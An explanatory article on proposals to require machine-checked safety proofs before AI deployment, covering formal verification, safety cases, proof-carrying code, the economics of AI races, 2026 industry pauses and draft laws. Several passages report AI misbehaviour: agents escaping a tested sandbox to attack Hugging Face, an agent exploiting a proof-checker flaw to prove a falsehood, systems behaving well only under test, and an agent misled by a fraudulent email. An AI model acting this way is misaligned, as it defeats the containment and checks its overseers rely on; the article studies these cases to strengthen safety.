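# Requiring Proof of Safety Before AI Is Deployed: Legal and Hardware-Enforced Proposals

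## What a safety proof is and what it proves

A proof requirement, set in law or built into hardware, allows a developer to deploy an AI system only with a machine-checked safety guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, compared the idea with drug approval, where a pharmaceutical company must satisfy government-appointed experts before selling a medicine. Under their proposal, the developer of a potentially harmful AI system would have to prove that the system meets standards society has agreed on, and powerful chips would run nothing without that proof.

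These proposals rest on formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated property for every input the proof covers. Engineers have used versions of it on chip designs and critical software for more than two decades. A very simple program is the easiest way to see what such a proof establishes and what it leaves open.

### Testing an adder and proving one

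A tester can check a program that adds two whole numbers by running it on pairs of numbers and comparing its answers with the right ones. If each number can be up to 64 binary digits long, there are $2^{128}$ possible pairs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all. The tester therefore tries only a sample. If a malicious programmer has planted a wrong answer for one pair, the program will pass unless the sample includes that pair.

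A proof goes another way. Suppose the program adds as children learn to at school: it works from the right-hand column to the left, and in each column it writes one digit and carries 0 or 1. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers formed by the last $k$ digits of the two inputs, $S_k$ the number formed by the digits written so far, and $c_k$ the carry. The claim to prove is that after every column

$$A_k + B_k = S_k + 10^k c_k.$$

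Before the program starts, every term except the power of ten is zero, so the claim holds. In each column the program combines two digits $a$ and $b$ with the carry $c_k$, and it must produce a digit $s$ and a new carry $c_{k+1}$ such that $a + b + c_k = s + 10c_{k+1}$. Only $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ combinations can occur, few enough to check them all. A line of algebra then shows that if the claim held after $k$ columns, it holds after $k+1$. After the last column, the claim means that the answer is right. The proof therefore covers numbers of any length, including pairs that nobody will ever type in.

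*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that the general way to prove safety is to find a property that is true in every starting state, stays true after each step of the program, and rules out the bad outcome. Computer scientists call a property that stays true in this way an invariant. (In logic, $\Pi_1$ refers to claims about every case and $\Sigma_1$ to claims that some case exists.) Passing a test settles only one case, which doesn't prove a program safe because an attacker needs only one exception.

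Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities, which no test had covered, and got out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By a theorem of Alan Turing's, no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Particular programs can still be proved safe, as the adder shows, but some safe programs have no proof. Tegmark and Omohundro go further. They argue that real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may well find it. This is right in principle for a finite machine, but the proof might amount to checking every state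 the machine can reach, up to $2^n$ of them for $n$ bits of memory, which Kang and Kim point out nobody can carry out. A regulator therefore learns little about whether a system is dangerous from a developer's failure to find a proof, and a proof requirement would keep out some safe systems along with the unsafe ones. Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system from the start so that a proof is available, rather than build it first and look for the proof afterwards.

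### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is cheap

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can check a proof by confirming that each step is valid. Finding a proof requires searching among candidate strings, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language in which mathematicians have written more than 23,000 machine-checked theorems. The checker is about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

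Requiring a safety proof is conceivable only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The developer, who wants to deploy, does the work of finding it. The authority runs a small program to check it, and doesn't need to know how the developer got the proof or whether an untrustworthy AI system wrote it.

Finding proofs has taken a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4, an operating-system core with a proof of its properties, as gargantuan, and they bet that AI would reduce that work. In 2023 they cited the progress of automated provers, which had gone from proving 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. The bet looks better since October 2026, when OpenAI published some 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof language with its own checker. But in mathematics the statement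 to be proved is usually clear before anyone starts, while for an AI system, writing that statement is a large part of the difficulty.

Even a small checker can have flaws. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 Lean's developers repaired a flaw in its kernel, the part that does the checking, which an OpenAI model had helped find. They later repaired three more that OpenAI had reported, and an OpenAI agent had already used one of these to prove a falsehood in two separate ways. A checker that accepts one falsehood can be made to accept anything. The usual remedies are to run a second, independent checker, to prove the checker itself correct, or to keep it short enough for people to read.

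### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Everyone agrees on what it means to add correctly, but for an AI system that gives advice or operates machinery, somebody has to define what counts as harm and how the system's outputs could lead to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the task among three components. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

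One proposed example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before anyone synthesises them. The specification would require the system to reject any sequence that could help make a pathogen or toxin, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the system would verify for each sequence whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Without a world model, one can verify only statements about inputs and outputs, such as that the program never prints a certain sequence, and not statements about outcomes, such as that nobody falls ill.

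"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a "Guaranteed Safe" AI system (Definition 3.1) as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a specification, a verifier and a world model. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided by collective deliberation. The verifier has to produce a proof, a bound on a probability, or at least an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases. The world model has to include every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much.

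An appendix states this formally. The system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks actions based on what the system has observed and done so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller allow for not knowing which distribution is correct. The specification $\psi$ assigns the policy and world model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. If $\psi$ were the probability that nobody is harmed, the permitted range might run from 0.999999 to 1.

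The definition does not cover how the AI system works inside, so a neural network that nobody understands could qualify if the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification. The definition is also looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it accepts an estimate that will converge eventually. Such an estimate gives a regulator no figure to compare with a limit on the day of deployment, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank it below what strong assurance needs. An effective proof requirement would have to accept only a proof or a bound.

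### What a regulator could ask for

Developers now rely mostly on tests, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. A failed test shows that a system can fail, but a clean record only limits how often it is likely to fail. If a system passes all of $n$ independent tests, a standard upper limit on its failure rate is $1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, with confidence $1 - \alpha$. At 99% confidence, ten thousand clean tests are still compatible with one failure in about 1,900 uses, and getting the limit below one in a million takes about 5.3 million clean tests.

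Even that holds only if the system later meets the same mix of inputs. *Lumos* (2025), a method for certifying systems built on language models, gives a confidence interval for safe behaviour over a chosen distribution of prompts, which may not match the prompts hostile users choose. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated its model for months, yet users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. They add that a system able to recognise a test could behave well only while under test, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal this.

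To make a safety case, a developer must present an argument as well as measurements. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, with the estimated probability below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of deployment. The developer might argue that the system is unable to cause the catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it behaves reliably despite having the ability. For very advanced systems, the argument might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The practice comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

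A safety case is useful because critics can attack each step, but its final probability is a judgement, only as good as its premises. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify a finished system, whereas in aerospace the argument develops from design decisions made from the beginning. They warn of "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. A safety case can include a proof but doesn't have to. Clymer and colleagues list formal certification among the possible arguments.

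A sound upper bound is a figure that the true probability of harm cannot exceed. It holds with certainty rather than at a confidence level such as 99%. For language models, researchers have so far computed sound bounds only for single prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a given check. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also covers one prompt at a time. Its algorithm explores the tree of possible responses and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Since the algorithm can miss harmful responses but never counts one that does not exist, the total is a sound *lower* bound on the probability of harm. A regulator could use this figure to reject a model but not to approve one. The method's upper bound comes from sampling, so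 it holds only at a stated confidence.

A full proof is the strongest evidence, because the verifier establishes that the probability of violating the specification is zero. Unlike weaker evidence, it covers every input and every sequence of events that the world model allows, but it establishes nothing about events that the model leaves out. The adder's proof shows that the program returns the sum, but not that the two amounts were in the same currency or that the chip carries out the program's instructions.

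Kang and Kim list four assumptions that a safety proof relies on but cannot establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. They single out the last as the one that engineers cannot take for granted, because an adversary will test it on the live system. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical behaviour of the hardware.

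Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much a safety proof can depend on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a proof establishes that a system will meet its specification for $n$ steps, and the world model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The proof then gives an assurance of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the system will meet its specification in the real world. Over a thousand steps, that is about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million.

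Proponents reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a certificate that puts the risk at zero may discourage people from reading the assumptions it depends on.

### Proof-carrying code

The mechanism that Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend to AI dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee described how an operating system can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches to the program a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before running the program, and if the check succeeds, it needs no further monitoring to enforce the policy.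 In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula stressed that the recipient needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority to vouch for the supplier. The early policies were modest, such as requiring a program to stay within its own memory. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the policy would be a safety specification for an AI system. AI would be allowed to write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

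*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design that requires a proof for each action instead of for the program. Every time an AI agent wants to use a tool, such as a payment service or an email account, it must supply a proof that the action respects a contract, and a gatekeeping program executes the request only if the proof is valid. In the paper's worked example, a travel agent's software may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send a client's passport only to the consulate. When a fraudulent email leads the AI agent to try sending the passport elsewhere, the gatekeeper does not execute the request, because no valid proof exists that it respects the contract. The guarantee holds whatever the agent intends, as long as the gatekeeper works and the models of the tools are accurate. It covers only actions that pass through the gatekeeper, and Ciliberto and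 colleagues say that it does not verify the AI model.

No developer deploys a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) with a proof or sound bound covering its behaviour. In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues judged existing verification techniques "not readily applicable" to large language models because the range of possible inputs and outputs is enormous, the models generate text partly by chance, and the failures that matter are rare.

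## Why proven safety might not be adopted without a requirement

Advocates of a proof requirement argue that even if safety proofs for frontier models become practical, companies would still skip them, because a company that paid for a proof would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't. Economists call this a market failure, in which each company does what is best for itself and the result is worse than an achievable alternative.

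### The argument from competition

Proving a system safe takes time and money, and it may reduce capability if a system simple enough to verify can do less. Customers can hardly see the benefit, since systems with and without a proof usually behave alike and differ only in rare cases. Much of the harm in those cases would fall on people who neither sell nor buy the system, so buyers and sellers don't fully account for it. A company that skips the proof also releases earlier and takes customers and investors from its rivals. Companies will therefore supply less proof than the public needs. If competitive pressure is strong enough, they will supply even less than they would choose for themselves if each could rely on the others to do the same.

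Advocates' main argument is that competition discourages companies from investing in safety. Tegmark and Omohundro doubted in 2023 that the AI rules then being drafted would be "sufficient to resist competitive pressures". They traced many of the harms of competition to social dilemmas, in which people or groups "take selfish actions when they would be better off cooperating". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, concludes that AI companies face the same problem, with all of them investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions in the race stay much the same.

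Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* adds that corporations owe a fiduciary duty to their shareholders within the law, so if governments regulate too little, "AI companies will pursue AI profits over preventing harms". The duty is looser than this suggests, because American courts rarely second-guess directors who spend money on safety for a business reason. Investors who can move their money elsewhere probably put more pressure on companies than the duty does.

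### Two companies

Suppose two companies sell competing AI systems, and each decides whether to verify its system or skip the proof. The table gives one company's profit for each combination of choices, and the other company faces the same figures.

| | Rival verifies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company verifies | 5 | 1 |
| Company skips | 8 | 4 |

Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to verify that their AI is safe or skip verification. If its rival verifies, a company earns 8 by skipping and 5 by verifying. If its rival skips, it earns 4 by skipping and 1 by verifying. Skipping earns 3 more either way, so both companies skip and earn 4 each, although both would rather verify and earn 5. A penalty above 3 for skipping makes verifying the better choice. With a penalty of 4, a company that skips earns 4 if its rival verifies and 0 if its rival skips, which is 1 less than it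 would earn by verifying in each case. Both companies then verify, and each earns 1 more than it did without the rule and pays no penalty, which is why a company might ask to be regulated. If the regulator catches only half of those who skip, the penalty has to exceed 6.

The table leaves out the risk to the public. If both companies earned 6 when both skipped, neither would ask for a rule, but outsiders would face the same risk as before. An agreement between the companies can solve their dilemma, but it won't protect outsiders when both are content to skip.

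The table also covers a single decision, whereas real companies compete year after year. Suppose each company verifies as long as the other does, and skips for good once the other has skipped. A company that skips gains 3 once and loses 1 in every later round. Both companies keep verifying without a regulator if each values next round's profit at least three quarters as much as this round's. This works only if each can see whether the other verified. A published proof would help, since rivals could check it themselves.

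Customers may also find out that a company skipped verification. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who ignore safety precautions may be exposed, after which nobody adopts their products. If an exposed company earns nothing and the rest of the table stays the same, a company whose rival verifies expects to earn more by verifying too once the chance of exposure is above three in eight. If its rival skips, the chance has to be above three in four. Between those values, both companies may verify or both may skip, depending on what each expects the other to do.

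### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

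A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where the "enmity" $e$ runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

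$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With two fully hostile teams and $\mu = 1$, each settles on $s = 0.5$, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams the figure is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both choose full safety. The teams in this model suffer from a disaster as much as anyone does, and they still cut corners, so the race alone can produce the result without any harm to outsiders.

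Surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. If two fully hostile teams with $\mu = 2$ know nothing about capabilities, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, weaker teams take risks, and the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a one-in-three chance of disaster. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the chance rises to about 42%. This is awkward for any scheme with public certificates, because competitors would learn from a certificate that its holder is ready to launch.

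Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions that teams race only once, that one winner takes the whole prize, and that safety only slows a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that developers need some safety for a system to be effective in the real world. That is true of everyday reliability but less true of the rare catastrophic failures that a proof requirement is meant to prevent.

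### What a proof costs the company that makes it

The argument depends on proof being a significant burden, but advocates of proof have tended to say that the burden would be small. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, and that other programs can match them once the learning is over. If AI tools extracted what a network has learned and rewrote it as verified software, they wrote, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". Dalrymple and colleagues claim that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems without them.

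Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, disagrees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so a plan to build verified software instead of generally capable AI is "uncompetitive". He would still use verified software wherever it performs better. So far the market has supported his view, since the leading general-purpose systems are all still neural networks three years after Tegmark and Omohundro wrote.

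If proving safety is almost no burden, a company can do it without falling behind, and the dilemma in the two-company table disappears. If verified systems are much worse than unverified ones, the dilemma is real, but a rule requiring proof also deprives the public of the better systems. The case for a requirement is strongest when the burden of proof is large enough to matter in a race but small compared with the harm that proof prevents.

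Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, but they argue that the cost of proof would fall with use. A company has to pay for rigorous tests of every new system, whereas a specification and a verification method, once developed, could be reused for many systems at a much lower cost each. Someone would still have to pay to develop these tools, and if they were shared, competitors would benefit as much as the company that paid, so each would gain by waiting. A government could solve that problem by funding the tools, without requiring anyone to use them.

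### Companies that already pay for proofs

Some companies, including chip makers, pay for proofs without being legally required to. Amazon's cloud division has used formal methods for years to check the design of its services, and the Firefox and Chrome browsers include cryptographic routines with machine-checked proofs. Omohundro reports that many organisations behind smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency automatically, pay for formal verification because errors can cost participants money.

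The people paying for these proofs were mostly protecting themselves. A chip maker has to replace faulty chips, a flaw in a smart contract drains its users' funds, and customers leave a cloud provider that loses their data. The properties they wanted to prove were also fairly easy to state, for instance that a circuit multiplies correctly or that money goes only where the contract allows.

AI companies will probably find buyers for proofs that protect the customer. A client would pay for an AI agent that provably cannot overspend the client's budget, the sort of guarantee that proof-carrying contracts offer. Customers seem much less likely to pay extra for a proven bound on the chance that a model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Without a requirement, companies will probably adopt some proofs, mostly where customers bear the losses, and too few where outsiders do.

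Omohundro also gives a simpler explanation for why proofs are scarce: human programmers find formal methods too difficult. If he is right, proofs will spread by themselves as AI systems take over the work. If competition is the obstacle, easier proofs will spread mainly where customers already want them. Past experience doesn't show which explanation is right, because until recently almost all proofs were difficult.

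### Whether rivals pull one another down

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the effect of competition by pairing participants in a game of repeated rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

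The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely at a limit of 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would play more cautiously. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. Both patterns fit the race argument, but the researchers found them only after their predictions had failed, and the players were individuals whose unsafe choices endangered nobody else.

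Recent theory is less pessimistic than the 2013 model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Whenever the leading system gets ahead of safety work, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, and if the risk is high enough, the firms do not race. Faster progress in safety also favours holding back, so making proofs easier to produce might make firms more willing to wait for them.

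In *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 model, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot promptly observe whether their rivals have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, in which case the pace depends on the developer who worries least.

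Gan (2026) models a race among three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together. Most of that gap comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds. If one lab alone slows to the pace that all three would choose jointly, its rivals slow somewhat, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule binds all three to that pace, the probability falls to 6%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its actual size.

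### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who sees competition as the main obstacle to safety, quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This matches the two-company table almost exactly, because a company that says it would accept a constraint gave it up when its rivals hadn't accepted it.

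OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the field to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which OpenAI pledged to match. The rest of Amodei's plan depended on cooperation within the industry and between countries.

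According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety, and later said that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay, that smaller research projects continued, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety-related work.

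None of this would have happened if skipping safety work were always the better choice, so competition clearly leaves companies some room for caution, perhaps more than the February episode suggested. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it went public, according to the Chinese edition of the same UA.News article. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the company also joined a major share index that day and a broker began recommending its shares. UA.News also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slower pace suits the labs financially because each new model costs more than the last.

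The pauses were also short and partial, and the companies say voluntary restraint isn't enough. Amodei wants the limits written into law because he sees no other way to make everyone comply. OpenAI wants industry-wide rules, since otherwise the more careful companies would lose to those that ignore the risks. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break cartel law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Some critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back smaller rivals, but the two-company example also predicts the companies' behaviour.

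### From some rule to a proof rule

Neither company asked for proofs. Amodei's proposals for federal law include risk assessments, tests and audits by government agencies or licensed organisations, evaluators placed inside companies, and limits on how fast the strongest models advance. OpenAI's proposal would require a company to show that it has reliable safeguards before moving to the next level of capability, and the first check would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Mark suggests an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which could require expert red-teaming before deployment.

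All of these would work in the two-company table, where a penalty above 3 has the same effect whatever the required safety measure is. Market failure is therefore a reason to require some safety measure worth its cost, though not necessarily a proof, or to make companies pay for the harm they cause, as liability law aims to do.

The better reason to prefer proofs is that a regulator can check them. A company in a race wants to satisfy its auditor with as little effort as possible. It can pad a safety case or prepare for a known test, but padding won't get an invalid proof past a machine checker. A regulator with a reliable checker would catch nearly everyone who skipped the proof, so the penalty wouldn't have to be much larger than what a company gains by skipping it. Racing companies would then want to keep the specification and the world model as weak as possible.

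A proof requirement would also change what companies compete over. Gan finds that if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A proof requirement would demand a result instead of a set share of computing power, so a lab could get ahead only by finding a valid proof sooner. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that US drug regulation leads companies to invest heavily in clinical trials, and that a comparable rule for AI would lead them to invest in safety.

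But clinical trials work as an incentive because a drug does little harm before it reaches patients, whereas AI can do serious harm before its release. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks before every new training run and before they use a model internally. A proof requirement would likewise have to count internal use as deployment to cover attacks like that one.

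## What a law requiring proof of safety would say

A one-sentence law could prohibit anyone from deploying an AI system of a certain kind unless a proof checker has accepted a guarantee that the system meets an approved safety specification. No legislature has passed such a law. Advocates have described parts of it in testimony, talks and papers, but they differ on who must supply the guarantee, what it must cover, when it is due, how strong it must be, and what happens to a company that deploys without one.

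### Who must prove what, and when

Most advocates place the burden of proof on the developer. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Assigning the burden is harder once someone else changes the system. A company that gives an open-weight model extra training has made a different system, and the original proof may not apply to it. Russell proposed that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But anyone who can alter the model can probably delete that code, unless the hardware prevents it.

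The guarantee could cover a model, a product or a single action. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers and a laboratory uses the same model to plan experiments. A proof about the model would have to cover every use, so its world model would have to describe almost anything that text can lead to. A proof about the bank's product could assume that the system reads only account queries and can call only a few functions. A proof about one action, as in the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, is narrower still. However, a law that covers only products would not apply to a stolen or published model used outside the product.

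The deadline for the proof matters because a proof is about one exact program. Nobody can prove how a network will behave before training has produced it, so a proof due before training could cover only things like the training procedure, the type of network, or the environment that will contain the network. A proof due before release can cover the finished system, but it comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. After each update, the proof is about a system that the company no longer runs. Developers who update often would therefore want a proof about a component that updates don't change, such as a gatekeeper that checks the system's actions.

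Lawmakers also need a threshold, or the rule would apply even to simple systems such as spam filters. The number of calculations used in training is the easiest threshold to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead match the strictness of the specification to the risk, which fits the law's purpose better but requires someone to judge the risk first.

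*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe", with specific rules, such as a fixed testing protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues advise governments to begin mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators have limited expertise, and to add rules over time. A proof requirement is about as specific as a rule can be, since every term in the specification needs a mathematical definition. Their advice is a reason to start by requiring proofs of a few well-understood properties and leave the rest to broader duties.

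The penalty has to outweigh what a company gains by skipping the proof. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, proposed removing a system from the market if it violates basic safety requirements, and Russell's later statement added possible fines. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress from California, went further in September, calling for criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. His certificate would cover containment, including kill switches and human permission for rewriting. A rich company can budget for a fine, but removal takes away the revenue that made skipping the proof attractive, and criminal penalties fall on people who can't pass them on to customers. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make punishment largely unnecessary with chips that won't run code that lacks a proof.

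### Tegmark's ban and the comparison with drugs

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed the boldest version in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared AGI without such bounds to a drug sold without any estimate of how many patients will suffer bad side effects.

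The words "at least" make a large difference, because a legislature could accept only a proof or a sound upper bound, or it could accept any number, including a statistical estimate from tests. The comparison with drugs supports the second, weaker rule. An American drug company must get permission to test a drug on people, run trials, usually in stages, and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose experts weigh the benefits against the harms. The company doesn't have to prove that the drug is safe. Even if none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, it may still affect one patient in 1,000, and the FDA can approve the drug anyway. The FDA also approves drugs with severe known side effects when the disease is worse, and it can withdraw a drug if later reports are bad.

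Drug approval shows that a government can make sellers supply evidence before a sale, and that an industry can survive such a rule, but not that the evidence should be a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for automatic enforcement also departs from the drug model, because a checker can confirm that a proof is valid but can't weigh a system's benefits against its harms. Society would have to weigh them in advance, when it writes the specification.

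There is still reason to be stricter with AI than with drugs. Hostile users search for prompts that make an AI system fail, whereas hardly anybody searches for a patient whom a drug will kill. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, so a trial can limit the damage by starting with a few volunteers, but there is no comparable way to try out an AI system that might help somebody start a pandemic.

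### Russell's red lines and his numbers

Russell thinks "safe" is too vague for a law, so he proposes that governments at minimum require proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified national security information, or defaming real people. He calls such proofs necessary but not sufficient for safety, and hopes the rule would push developers to research predictable and controllable systems.

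Some of his examples are much easier to formalise than others. A rule against copying can become a rule about which files and network connections a system can reach, which engineers know how to state precisely. A sentence is defamatory only if it is false and damages someone's reputation, so proving that a system never defames anyone would need a world model containing the facts about every living person. A first law would do better to start with the computer-security examples.

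Russell's written statement gives no numerical target, but he has given numbers in interviews. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said they were 10 to 50 million times too dangerous. By then he was also citing engineers at AI companies who, he said, estimated the risk of extinction at 60 or 70%.

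These factors compare different things. The executives and engineers guessed the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, while Russell's target is a chance per year. If a 20% chance were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times the target of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it would be about 220,000 times the target. The exact factor means little, but a 20% chance would have to be spread over more than 20 million years to meet the target.

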